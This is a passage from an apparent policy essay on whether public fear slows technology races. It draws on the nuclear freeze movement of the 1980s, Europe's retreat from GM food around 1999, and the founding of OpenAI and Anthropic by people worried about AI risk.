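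Peace groups were already asking the United States to stop making nuclear weapons. In 1979 Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, told them that most Americans would agree with them if they asked both superpowers to stop. Her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" proposed a mutual freeze on testing, production and deployment, so people could support it without believing that their own country should hold back alone.

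The idea spread quickly, according to the historian Lawrence Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed a freeze. On 12 June, nearly a million people by Wittner's estimate, and hundreds of thousands by Overpeck's, rallied against nuclear weapons in New York. That autumn, ten states and some cities and counties, together covering about a third of the American electorate, voted on a freeze. Nine of the ten states approved it. According to Ballotpedia, support was 76% in Wisconsin (the first state to vote), 66% in New Jersey, 59% in Rhode Island and 45% in Arizona (the only state to reject it). In California, where Reagan had campaigned against the measure, it passed with 52.3%, according to the UC Law SF ballot archive (1982).

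These results reflected an opinion that most Americans already held. Fiske found that 77% of Americans supported a mutual freeze and that support had been steady since 1945. Wittner reports average support of 72% in five polls taken in 1983, almost the same as in 1982. The campaign made this opinion more salient, and the ballots made it close to common knowledge because every member of Congress could see how many local voters shared it.

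Public support for a freeze was wide but fairly shallow. The campaign's petitions carried 2.3 million signatures, about 1% of the population, and Fiske summarises what people did about nuclear war as "Most people do nothing." Overpeck notes that as many as eight in ten Americans supported a freeze in 1982, but that about as many doubted the Soviet Union would honour one. So a politician could agree with voters about the danger of nuclear war and still oppose the freeze by arguing that the Soviet Union would cheat.

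European protesters had a more specific concern, since the new missiles would be stationed near their homes. About 250,000 people marched in Bonn in October 1981, and larger crowds turned out across Western Europe in October 1983. Yet in 1983 West German and British voters kept governments in office that had promised to accept the missiles.

### What *The Day After* changed in its viewers

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. According to Overpeck, 46% of American homes with a television tuned in, and about 100 million people watched. Freeze groups organised viewing parties and provided discussion guides. One activist boasted that ABC was doing a $7 million advertising job for the cause, while conservatives expected the film to cause mass hysteria.

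*Before and After "The Day After"* (Adams, 1984) reports a nationwide telephone survey from the evening of the broadcast, with 510 interviews before the film and 418 after it. Support for a mutual freeze did not change, and neither did opinions about how likely or how severe a nuclear war would be. The one significant shift helped Reagan. The share of respondents who declined to say whether he or Walter Mondale, a Democratic candidate for president, was more likely to preside over a nuclear war rose from 47% before the film to 58% after it. A later article on the same research, *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986), calls this a "rally-round-the-flag" effect.

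For *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) interviewed a sample of households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards, so they could detect effects of the publicity that a survey begun on the evening of the broadcast would miss. Nuclear war became more salient to respondents, and they became more pessimistic about surviving one and less confident that they could help prevent it. But more of them intended to act against nuclear weapons. Many of these changes also appeared in people who had not watched the film, so the controversy probably mattered as much as the film.

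Fiske's review covers many other studies of the film, including one by the political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman. They found that viewers became more pessimistic about the availability of food, shelter and medical care after a nuclear attack, and that less-educated viewers were especially likely to think and worry more about nuclear war. But the studies repeatedly found no change in views on arms control or defence spending, and the increased attention to the subject faded within several weeks. People who contacted anti-nuclear groups mostly wanted information.

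One reason is that most viewers already supported a freeze, so support had little room to grow. Another is that almost nobody on either side denied that nuclear war would be terrible. They disagreed about how to prevent it, which the film did not address. Reagan's supporters understood this quickly. In a memo in a Reagan Library file (2022), someone who had seen the film warned defence advocates that they could damage their own case by seeming to play down its theme. Secretary of State George Shultz went on air straight after the broadcast to say that nuclear war was unacceptable and that American weapons existed to prevent it.

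### Nuclear winter

Three weeks before the film, the astronomer Carl Sagan wrote in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, that smoke and dust from a nuclear war could darken and freeze much of the planet. He asked readers to write to Reagan and to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023) describes how Sagan and four colleagues hired a public relations firm, held a conference with a satellite link to Soviet scientists, and publicized their findings before their paper appeared in *Science*. In their baseline case, a 5,000-megaton war, land temperatures fell to −25°C.

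If Sagan's team was right, a country that destroyed its enemy without being hit in return might still starve. This gave each side a reason not to attack even if the other could not retaliate. It was a weaker reason not to build weapons, and governments that already relied on deterrence could answer that they had no plans to start a war. By 1986 other climate modellers were predicting much milder cooling.

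The theory of nuclear winter did not set off a new wave of fear either. Powell finds in polling data that the public's belief that nuclear war was near peaked in 1982, before either the theory or the film reached the public. If the theory affected policy, it was probably through the scientists involved, some of whom had access to the Soviet leadership.

### Votes and money in Washington

Reagan's officials took the campaign seriously well before the film. Wittner quotes David Gergen, the White House communications director, who recalled that many of his colleagues saw the campaign as "a dagger pointed at the heart" of Reagan's defence plans. Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, told Wittner that they had worried about losing support in Congress for new weapons, and about the 1984 election. He led a group from several departments, including Defense and State, whose members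 toured the country to argue against the freeze.

The pressure reached Congress. On 5 August 1982 the House of Representatives voted 204 to 202 for a softer resolution backed by the administration instead of a freeze (Voteview, *97th Congress > House > Vote 590*, 1982). In his *Diary Entry* that day, Reagan (1982) partly credited his phone calls to members for the result. The following May the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149 (Voteview, *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*, 1983).

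The November 1982 election accounts for only part of that swing. CBS polling, reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *A strong vote for nuclear freeze* (1982), found that 55% of new House members favoured the freeze, compared with 49% of incumbents. Among about 80 newcomers, that six-point gap amounts to roughly five votes.

The resolution had also become easier to support. It was not binding, and Reagan's allies had amended it so that any freeze would lapse unless arms reductions followed within a set time (NZPA-Reuter, *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*). Illinois Issues (1983) judged that the final text neither endorsed Reagan's policy nor fully rejected it. In a statement held by the Reagan Library (1983), Reagan called an immediate freeze "fundamentally flawed" but welcomed one of the amendments. The Senate rejected a similar resolution.

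Congress had more influence over money. In December 1982 the House refused to pay for the first MX missiles, a new long-range weapon that could carry ten warheads. Three weeks after passing the freeze resolution, the House released money for testing the MX, partly because Reagan had promised moderate Democrats a more flexible position in arms talks. In 1985 Congress limited the missile to 50 in existing silos, half the number Reagan wanted. Reagan therefore had to make concessions to win votes for the MX, some of them on arms control. But some members opposed the missile because they doubted it could survive a Soviet attack, and they would have had those doubts without any campaign.

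In *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf (2018) argues that the Reagan administration had meant to delay arms talks with the Soviet Union until it had finished modernising its weapons, but agreed to start them sooner because of the freeze movement. The dates are consistent with this. Congressional sponsors introduced their freeze resolutions in March 1982, Reagan announced a proposal on long-range weapons in May, and talks opened at the end of June. The Congressional Research Service (1982) remarked in a brief that the administration's delay in making a proposal had left a void that supporters of a freeze sought to fill.

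Knopf took part in the movement as a student but claims only limited success for it. He finds that once negotiations began in earnest, protesters had little influence over their content. In an earlier statistical study, *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, Knopf (1998) found that protest was a significant source of American decisions to seek strategic arms talks during the Cold War. But protest tends to rise when US-Soviet relations are bad, and bad relations give a president other reasons to seek talks.

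Weapons programmes continued throughout the campaign. The American missiles began arriving in Western Europe in November 1983, and the first MX missiles entered service in 1986. The Soviet stockpile also grew until about 1986. So the campaign put much more political pressure on governments to negotiate than to stop building weapons.

### What frightened Reagan

Reagan watched a tape of *The Day After* six weeks before the public saw it. In his *Diary Entry* for 10 October, Reagan (1983) called it "powerfully done", said it left him "greatly depressed", and concluded that the country had to do all it could "to have a deterrent & to see there is never a nuclear war". His fear of nuclear war gave him a reason to keep building weapons as well as to avoid fighting. Overpeck notes that Reagan later connected the danger with his decision to speed up research on the Strategic Defense Initiative,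 a planned missile shield that the Soviet government saw as a new stage of the arms race.

Reagan had other reasons for alarm that autumn. In early November, as Overpeck describes, the Soviet military nearly mistook a NATO exercise called Able Archer for the start of a real attack. On 18 November his defence secretary and top general briefed him on plans for responding to a nuclear attack, which he found sobering. In his diary entry for that day, he also wrote that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that someone should tell them nobody in Washington intended one.

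On 16 January 1984 Reagan gave a much more conciliatory speech, saying that the two countries shared an interest in avoiding war and reducing their arsenals. The speech came two months after the film and ten months before an election. Reagan said that America's recovered strength had put it in its best position for years to deal with Moscow, and he had already begun exploring contacts early in 1983, when he met the Soviet ambassador in private. The film may have affected his feelings without changing his plans. In a book described by ABC17 News, the American media scholar David Craig nonetheless credits the film with helping to end the Cold War.

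Wittner offers better evidence that public pressure reached Reagan. According to Shultz's memoirs, Reagan told him in the autumn of 1983 that if "arms control remains an issue", perhaps he should see Andropov and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Reagan made the remark in private, so he had little reason to say it for effect, and he linked the idea directly to the prominence of the issue. But a president who thought nuclear weapons essential would have been unlikely to respond to pressure by proposing to eliminate them. Knopf suggests that the movement drew out an anti-nuclear feeling Reagan already had, which seems about right.

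### Who caused the 1987 treaty?

European protest probably influenced the treaty's terms as well as its timing. In November 1981, five weeks after the Bonn march, Reagan offered to cancel the new American missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own medium-range missiles. This "zero option" appealed to the European public, and many observers thought its Pentagon supporters liked it because Moscow was bound to refuse. The offer committed the United States to little as long as Moscow did refuse. When the Soviet Union accepted essentially the same bargain six years later, the United States could not easily withdraw its own proposal, though Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger both criticised the deal.

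People who credit the arms build-up start from the same proposal. The Soviet Union rejected it in 1981 and walked out of the talks in November 1983, the day after West Germany's parliament agreed to accept the missiles. It returned to arms talks in 1985, with American missiles already in place, and eventually agreed to destroy 1,846 missiles in exchange for the United States destroying 846. If the protesters had stopped the deployment, the United States would have had little to trade. Reagan also won 49 states in 1984 against a party that had put the freeze in its platform. Wittner's claim that the movement helped to constrain Reagan therefore has a serious problem, since by his own account the movement lost its momentum after 1983 and then dwindled.

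The build-up does not explain the timing of the deal either. For more than a year after the missiles began to arrive, Moscow offered nothing comparable. The largest change came in March 1985, when Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader. He proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000, accepted intrusive inspections that his predecessors had refused, and in February 1987 dropped his demand that a deal on medium-range missiles wait for limits on Reagan's missile shield.

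Economic trouble was part of Gorbachev's reasoning. In October 1986 he told colleagues that the Soviet Union would lose another round of the arms race because it was already at the limit of what it could afford. But the economy had been slowing for a decade under leaders who made no such concessions, and scrapping missiles already built would save little money by itself. He wanted a calmer relationship that would let him cut military spending generally.

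The treaty probably required both Gorbachev and an American president willing to accept his offer. The protests had helped bring about that offer and get Washington to negotiate earlier, but there is little sign that they could have produced a treaty with Andropov still in power.

### A rival without voters

If public fear affects only countries where voters can punish their leaders, it may weaken only one side of a race. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2025) criticizes disarmament movements for this reason, arguing that they are much more likely to affect democracies than dictatorships. Soviet citizens had no free elections or free press through which to demand a freeze, and the state promoted peace campaigns aimed at the West.

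The alarm about Able Archer in 1983 suggests that some Soviet leaders were afraid, but they chiefly feared an American attack, and that kind of fear tends to make a government arm. Gorbachev worried more about the weapons themselves. Wittner quotes him saying in 1988 that his "new thinking" had absorbed the conclusions of the public and the scientific community, including Western doctors, scientists and anti-war groups, whose leaders he met often. Long afterwards he also called the research on nuclear winter a great stimulus to act. He had some reason to flatter these groups, which were useful allies, and a leader's memories of his own motives may be unreliable, but he also made sacrifices to act on his belief that the weapons were dangerous.

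In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same, a step that Wittner traces partly to the advice of Western campaigners. He extended the halt several times. In May 1986, after the Chernobyl nuclear accident, he said on television that it had shown what an abyss a nuclear war would open. The decision to stop testing took far fewer people in Moscow than in Washington, where a president also had to deal with Congress and an election. The Reagan administration said that it needed tests to keep its weapons reliable and went on testing. In February 1987, after an 18-month halt, the Soviet Union resumed its own tests.

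## Genetically modified crops in Europe: when customers changed what companies could sell

Europeans who distrusted genetically modified (GM) food could refuse to buy it, whereas people who feared nuclear weapons had to work through governments. GM crops are plants whose genes scientists have altered in a laboratory, often by adding a gene from another species. The first important ones helped farmers by surviving weedkiller or killing insects. In 1996 British shoppers were buying GM food with little objection, but by the summer of 1999 every major British supermarket chain was removing it from its own brands, although no law required this.

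### Soya that nobody had kept apart

The industry had some reason to expect an easy start, because British shoppers bought GM food when it was clearly labelled and cheaper. The British company Zeneca sold purée made from GM tomatoes in conspicuously labelled cans, next to the ordinary kind and for about 18% less, according to The Conversation's *Whatever happened to bans on GM produce in British supermarkets*. In the summer of 1996 the GM purée outsold every competitor, according to Mohorčich (2018), *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach Us…?*

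Soya, by contrast, arrived with modified and ordinary beans mixed together. The American company Monsanto had developed a bean that tolerated its own weedkiller, Roundup, and American traders mixed it with the ordinary crop because separating the two would have been difficult and expensive. The Independent's *Focus* notes that the United States grew 40% of the world's soya. The first mixed shipments reached Germany and the Netherlands in early November 1996. The Independent's *Row deepens over genetic engineering* (1996) warned that the beans would soon be in hundreds of foods, including bread, margarine and chocolate, with no mention on the label and no benefit to shoppers.

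GM food also came at a bad time. In March 1996 the British government had announced that people were probably catching a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. *The 'Great GM Food Debate'* (Durant and Lindsey, 2000), a study for the British Parliament, observes that many people took this as proof that officials could not be trusted on food safety. In January 1999 a quarter of British newspaper articles about GM food still mentioned BSE.

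### What happened to public opinion

Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, asked people in every member state whether GM food was useful, risky, morally acceptable and worth encouraging. In *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, the social psychologist George Gaskell (2000) sorted the answers into supporters, supporters who saw a risk but accepted it, and opponents. Among people who fitted one of these groups, the share of opponents rose from 39% in 1996 to 53% in 1999. The 1999 share was 81% in Greece, 53% in Britain and 25% in the Netherlands.

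Those percentages leave out about half the sample, whose answers were incomplete or fitted no common pattern. Among everyone interviewed, GM food lost supporters faster than it gained opponents: the two kinds of supporter together fell from 32% to 21%, while opponents rose only from 20% to 24%. This matters for what the shops did next, because a shop may risk annoying some customers to sell a product that others want, but it has little reason to do so when hardly anyone wants the product.

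Europeans had not turned against biotechnology in general. In the same survey, only 13% of people with a settled view opposed using modified bacteria to make medicines. Gaskell concludes that people tolerate a risk when they see a substantial benefit, and that the lack of such a benefit was the "Achilles heel" of the first GM foods.

The British argument over GM food peaked in February 1999. On the 6th and 7th, the *Daily Mail* and the *Independent on Sunday* launched campaigns for a moratorium. On the 12th, the *Guardian* published a letter from 22 scientists in support of Arpad Pusztai, who had said on television that GM potatoes harmed rats. His results were still unpublished, and other scientists disputed them. GM food then stayed on the front pages for more than a week. When the prime minister, Tony Blair, said he ate it, the *Daily Mirror* called him "The Prime Monster". Science journalists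 wrote none of the news articles that Durant and Lindsey examined from the two days when the story broke.

Newspapers had commercial reasons to sound alarmed. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *Science in the Media* lists competition between newspapers as one reason for their campaign on GM food, because several editors saw the issue as a popular cause.

### Supermarkets compete to reassure

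Iceland, a frozen-food chain whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, decided in April 1998 to remove GM ingredients from its own-label products. The larger chains waited almost a year. Marks & Spencer announced the same policy in mid-March 1999, and Sainsbury's followed a day later, according to *Sainsburys pledges GM-free food* (1999) from the farming news service FWi. Sainsbury's also formed a group with Carrefour of France, Migros of Switzerland and others to find unmodified ingredients. That week edie's *Sainsbury's heads international anti-GM retailers consortium* reported that Tesco and Safeway were the only British chains without plans to follow.

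Tesco, the largest supermarket chain, gave in six weeks later, on the same day as the food manufacturer Unilever. FWi's *Food giants join GM ban* (1999) reports that one in four Tesco customers had asked it to remove GM products. Nestlé, Cadbury and Northern Foods followed within ten days (FWi, *Northern Foods bans GM foods*, 1999).

Even if one customer in four wanted GM ingredients removed, they were a minority. Marks & Spencer admitted to a parliamentary inquiry that only a small percentage of its customers had asked for their removal. The minority got its way because almost nobody wanted the ingredients kept. FWi's *Now Big Guns say No to GM* quotes a Tesco director as saying that customers thought GM products "offer no new benefits".

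Supermarkets also had a financial reason to drop GM ingredients. The Independent reported that Tesco had a turnover of £18.5 billion and that just over 150 of its 20,000 own-label products, less than 1%, contained modified soya or maize. If worried shoppers had taken even 1% of Tesco's business elsewhere, it would have lost £185 million of sales a year. Switching to ordinary soya was unlikely to drive customers away. Each chain that dropped GM ingredients also made it riskier for the rest to keep them, because worried shoppers then had somewhere else to go.

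Unlike the developer in the earlier example, who got ahead by racing alone, a company that kept selling genetically modified food after its competitors stopped fell behind. The chains therefore did not have to trust each other, agree on anything or believe the food was dangerous. Gaskell judges that they acted mainly to protect their competitive position, and Iceland's chief executive may have been the only one of their leaders with a strong personal conviction.

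The withdrawals then increased public fear. People in Gaskell's focus groups took them as confirmation that they had been eating unsafe food for years without being told. This is very close to the availability cascade that Kuran and Sunstein describe, except that some of the people who started it were only protecting their sales.

The change cost money. Sainsbury's checked more than 12,000 products with over 1,000 suppliers before it declared its own-brand products free of GM ingredients in July, according to FWi's *Sainsburys eliminates GM food* (1999). It probably would not have done this without the public alarm, given how well the tomato purée had sold. But Sainsbury's and Asda had started looking for unmodified soya as early as November 1996, so the press campaign of 1999 sped up a change that was already under way.

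### Suppliers, governments and investors

Supermarkets buy from manufacturers, which buy from traders, which buy from farmers, who buy seed from companies such as Monsanto. A refusal to buy at the shop therefore affects every business back to the seed company. Mohorčich, following the sociologist Rachel Schurman and the political scientist William Munro, adds that a few companies dominated European food retailing. In late 2000, Tesco, Sainsbury's and Asda had 60% of the British market, according to trade figures quoted by the campaign site GMWatch in *Tesco and Asda act to phase out meat and dairy products*. Decisions by a few retailers could therefore close most of that market to genetically modified food.

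Suppliers responded to European demand for unmodified crops. Just Food reported that the processor Central Soya converted its Bordeaux plant to unmodified beans. Some farmers outside Europe avoided GM seed because they feared losing European buyers. American soya exports to Europe fell from 9.8 million tonnes in 1995 to 6.8 million in 1999, according to the trade yearbook that GMWatch cites. Their value fell by more, from $2.1 billion in 1996 to $1.1 billion in 1999, according to newspaper figures repeated in GMWatch's *The lost markets of genetic engineering*. Lower soya prices probably account for part of the fall in value, and neither series shows how much of the decline was due to GM beans.

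Governments moved later and less willingly. Blair rejected the opposition's calls for a moratorium throughout February, and one of his ministers was defending GM food hours before Tesco's announcement. The French government still supported the technology in 1997, but by 1999 it was pressing for the European Union to suspend all new authorisations. Governments that wanted delay could object to each application or ask for more data, and approvals stopped without a formal decision.

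The start date of the halt is disputed. The countries that later complained about it dated it from October 1998, according to ASIL's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*, while the panel that heard the complaint found a halt from June 1999. If the earlier date is right, most of the supermarkets acted after the halt began. But the halt applied to new crops. Monsanto's soya already had approval and stayed legal, so the supermarkets were removing a product they were free to sell.

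Labelling law also played a part. From September 1998, European rules required labels on foods with GM ingredients, so retailers had to either add a label that might put customers off or change the recipe. The supermarket chain Iceland had made its decision five months before the rules took effect.

Investors reacted to customers rather than to evidence of harm. In a May 1999 note titled *GMOs are dead*, Deutsche Bank analyst Timothy Ramey told clients to sell shares in seed companies. He thought the crops were safe and good for the environment but called the term GMO "a liability", according to edie's *European bank warns against investing in GMOs*. Monsanto's shares fell 11% in the six months to late August, while stock markets generally rose. In December the company agreed to a $26.6 billion merger with the drug maker Pharmacia & Upjohn and planned to sell up to a fifth of its farm business,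 as CNNfn's *Monsanto, P&U to merge* (1999) reported. The same month, Novartis and AstraZeneca announced plans to spin off their farm businesses and merge them into a new company.

The Los Angeles Times' *Pharmacia & Upjohn, Monsanto to Merge in $26.5-Billion Deal* attributed investors' worries about Monsanto to a weak farm economy as well as consumer resistance. Still, Monsanto's chief executive, Robert Shapiro, conceded to a Greenpeace audience that the company had "irritated and antagonized more people than we have persuaded", according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Genetically Modified Food Debate*.

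### Europe stopped and the Americas did not

The official halt ended in 2004, when the European Union approved a variety of sweet maize, but GM products did not come back. That July Greenpeace searched supermarkets for food with GM labels and found none in Italy, Spain, Austria, Sweden or Greece. The highest count was 14 products, in France, according to Times Higher Education's *GM ingredients rare in European supermarkets, finds Greenpeace survey* (2004). *Climate change for biotechnology?* (Gaskell, Allum and colleagues, 2003) found that opposition in Britain had already eased after 1999. Supermarkets there kept their policies anyway, as no chain had much to gain by being the first to bring GM ingredients back.

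Seed companies eventually gave up on introducing new GM crops to European farms. The German company BASF won approval for a GM potato, Amflora, in 2010, then withdrew it and moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to the United States in 2012. Monsanto dropped most of its pending applications the following year. When Mohorčich wrote in 2018, European farmers could legally grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize, and grew it mainly in Spain.

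Elsewhere, planting of GM crops grew from 1.7 million hectares in 1996 to 39.9 million in 1999 and 185.1 million in 2016. The United States, Brazil and Argentina accounted for 79% of the 2016 total. Worry about customers had some effect in the United States, where restaurant chains' doubts helped to end the GM potato and companies shelved a GM wheat. But most of what farmers planted went into animal feed, cotton or processed ingredients, which shoppers seldom think about. *From Streets to Suites*, a study of German drug companies, found that the movement against biotechnology made investment seem more uncertain and led some firms to favour projects abroad.

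The main weakness of this case as a precedent for AI is that Europeans who feared GM food could avoid it once their local shops stopped selling it, even if Americans kept eating it. But a superintelligence that escaped human control would be as dangerous to the countries that had refused to build one as to the country that built it.

The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged Europe's halt on GM approvals at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. In September 2006, a WTO panel ruled that the halt had caused undue delay, according to USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*. According to IISD's account of the interim ruling, 24 products were delayed, and countries with national bans had failed to justify them scientifically. The European Commission replied that it had never banned safe GM products and had approved more than 30, according to CORDIS's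 *WTO panel rules EU moratorium on GMOs was illegal*. The ruling could do little to get GM products into shops, because trade law binds governments but leaves shoppers and supermarkets free to refuse a product.

### An incentive that did not depend on the facts

The scientific consensus, in 1999 and since, has been that approved GM crops are as safe to eat as conventional ones, but this did not protect the companies that sold them. After a report to the US Congress backed the technology's safety, the investment analyst Sano Shimoda told Osborne, a reporter for the trade publication BioWorld, that the report would change little in the short run because global worries would decide the market.

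As at Love Canal, the fear was costly whether or not it was correct. Customers could likewise put pressure on a safe AI developer and spare a reckless one if the public confused the two. In 1999, shoppers relied on newspapers and supermarkets that had their own reasons for what they said and did.

The shoppers' objections were reasonable. They were right that traders had mixed GM soya with conventional soya without asking them, and that they gained nothing from it. Someone who gets no benefit from an ingredient has a reason to avoid it even if the chance of harm is tiny, so GM food lost its market without most people having to be very afraid of it.

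### Why holding back was cheap

Food companies could buy unmodified soya and maize from other suppliers, though this took some trouble and they may have had to pay more. Shoppers gave up nothing they valued. Going without GM crops also did not weaken a country militarily, whereas a government that gave up nuclear weapons had to worry about rivals that kept them. If any of these conditions had been different, mild public unease would have met much stronger resistance.

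The structure of the food industry also helped the European campaign. Schurman and Munro, in *Targeting capital*, compare similar campaigns in Britain and the United States and find that the British one effectively closed the market to GM food, while the American one had a negligible effect. Schurman (2004), in *Fighting "frankenfoods"*, identifies industry structure as a primary reason for the European campaign's success. Their argument is persuasive, but Americans also started out more favourable to GM food, so industry structure cannot explain the whole difference. *Consumer activism, EU institutions and global markets* is more cautious, attributing the campaign's success to unusual circumstances and expecting it to be harder to repeat.

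Customers who stopped using AI would give up a product that many of them find useful. They could instead switch developers, as Tesco's customers could have switched to Sainsbury's, but that would reward caution only if they could tell which developer was more careful.

### Gene editing in 2026

European law is loosening for crops made with newer methods such as gene editing, which changes a plant's DNA at a chosen point, often without adding anything from another species. In 2018 the European Union's highest court ruled that gene-edited plants fell under the existing GM law. The Parliament and the member states adopted separate rules on 17 June 2026. According to the European Commission, the new rules became law on 16 July 2026 but do not apply until 17 July 2028. Until then the old law covers these plants.

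The new regulation creates two categories of plants (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, 2026). Plants equivalent to those that conventional breeding could produce will go through a simpler procedure, after which the law will treat them like any other plant. Plants with more complex changes will still need a risk assessment, an authorisation and a GM label. The regulation does not cover edited farm animals or microorganisms, and older kinds of GM crop stay under the old law.

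Supporters have learned to talk about benefits. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) promotes plants that resist pests and a changing climate and need fewer pesticides. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (2026) mentions low-gluten wheat, which some shoppers might want. Critics quoted in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) say the Parliament has failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. Food from plants in the simpler category will not need a GM label, so shoppers who distrust it will find it harder to avoid than GM food was in 1999.

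## AI companies founded by people who feared AI

Several of the people who most feared AI started AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. They expected someone to build dangerous AI whatever they did, and they wanted the builder to be careful. Their decision is the strongest evidence that belief in AI risk can speed up a race, because some of them wrote in private emails, before they had anything to sell, that fear was a reason for entering it.

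### How the worry reached people with money

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, founded an institute to build a superintelligence. He soon came to think that such a system could be fatal unless somebody first worked out how to give it the right goals. He spent years writing about the problem, often on LessWrong, a forum he started in 2009.

Some of the people who took an interest in AI risk wanted to build AI themselves. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and a year later Legg gave LessWrong a candid interview about the risks, according to NZEdge's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested in DeepMind and later in Anthropic. Backreaction's *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011) describes him telling a conference in Copenhagen that he feared AIs would wipe people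 out once they became superior to humans.

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the argument to many more readers with his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Elon Musk recommended it that summer. In a February 2015 blog post, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, praised the book and called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

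Altman tweeted in February 2023 that "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", in a message quoted by Smoking Robot. He added that Yudkowsky had interested many in Altman's circle in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. The tweet was partly a tease aimed at a critic, and it doesn't measure Yudkowsky's influence. Two months earlier Yudkowsky could not recall ever meeting Altman, so his influence on Altman probably came through his writing and his readers. Yudkowsky doesn't dispute that the effect was to accelerate AGI, since he regards OpenAI's launch as a disaster for humanity's chances of survival.

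### "Someone other than Google"

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. In another email, listed by The Tech Emails, Altman described the mission as creating "the first general AI" and using it for "individual empowerment". OpenAI launched as a nonprofit in December 2015, with Musk as its most important early donor.

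Altman knew that Musk was rich and afraid of AI, so he had a reason to describe the project in those terms when he asked for his help. Musk had less reason to pretend, because he was the one paying. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes him as writing that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". Fortune (2024) reported that in 2018, when he wanted to attach OpenAI to his company Tesla, he was still judging its chances of being "a counterweight to Google".

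Much of this fear was about who would win the race to build AI. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, fear of a rival winning makes racing more attractive, and only fear of losing control makes holding back more attractive. Musk and Altman had voiced both fears, but a rival laboratory could address only the first.

The founders soon had the same fear about each other. In 2017, co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Musk that they shared his worry about Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship", but objected to a company structure that could have given Musk the same power. Musk left the board in early 2018. OpenAI (2025) gave a gentler account of its origins in a letter to California's attorney general, saying that it grew out of "a conversation around a kitchen table" about developing AGI for humanity rather than private profit.

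### The split that produced Anthropic

Dario Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016, rose to vice president of research and helped create the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. He left with several colleagues in late 2020, and in 2021 they launched Anthropic, promising to prioritise safety. eWeek's *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes a disagreement over principles and a personal falling-out. Amodei has said in interviews that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own.

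OpenAI's founders decided that the world needed a more careful laboratory than Google's, and five years later some of their senior researchers came to the same conclusion about OpenAI. Musk founded xAI in 2023 and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and both spoke of safety when they did. Anyone who distrusts the leading companies can use the same reasoning, and each person who acts on it adds another competitor.

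Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) reports that Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in early 2022 but kept it from the public while it did safety research. OpenAI had considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's project and told his staff to get a chatbot ready as fast as possible, according to four people familiar with the matter. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Withholding Claude was a real sacrifice for Anthropic, which then spent about three years catching up, but rumours of the unreleased chatbot still led OpenAI to hurry.

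### The argument for careful entrants

The founders' reasoning comes down to four claims:

1. Someone will build advanced AI anyway.
2. The builder's care affects how it turns out.
3. Careful people should therefore be among those at the front.
4. Staying at the front requires competing.

**Someone will build it anyway.** Altman's "almost definitely not" answered whether humanity could avoid ever developing AI, but his own decision could affect only when it arrived and who built it. He thought he could recruit many of the top 50 or so researchers, and a group that small might also have been persuaded not to build it. Computing power was getting cheaper and knowledge was spreading, so 50 researchers declining in 2015 would probably have delayed AI by a few years at most. Even so, a few years would be worth a lot if researchers used them to learn how to control such systems.

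**Care affects the outcome.** This is true only if some precautions work. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, a careful company that builds one may fail as badly as a careless one. But careful companies can at least test their models and delay them. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, cites testimony by Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models and met no pushback. Achiam (2023), an OpenAI employee who had strongly opposed commercialisation in 2019, called Altman's record on safety "Far from perfect" but much better than most alternatives. He disclosed a financial interest in the company.

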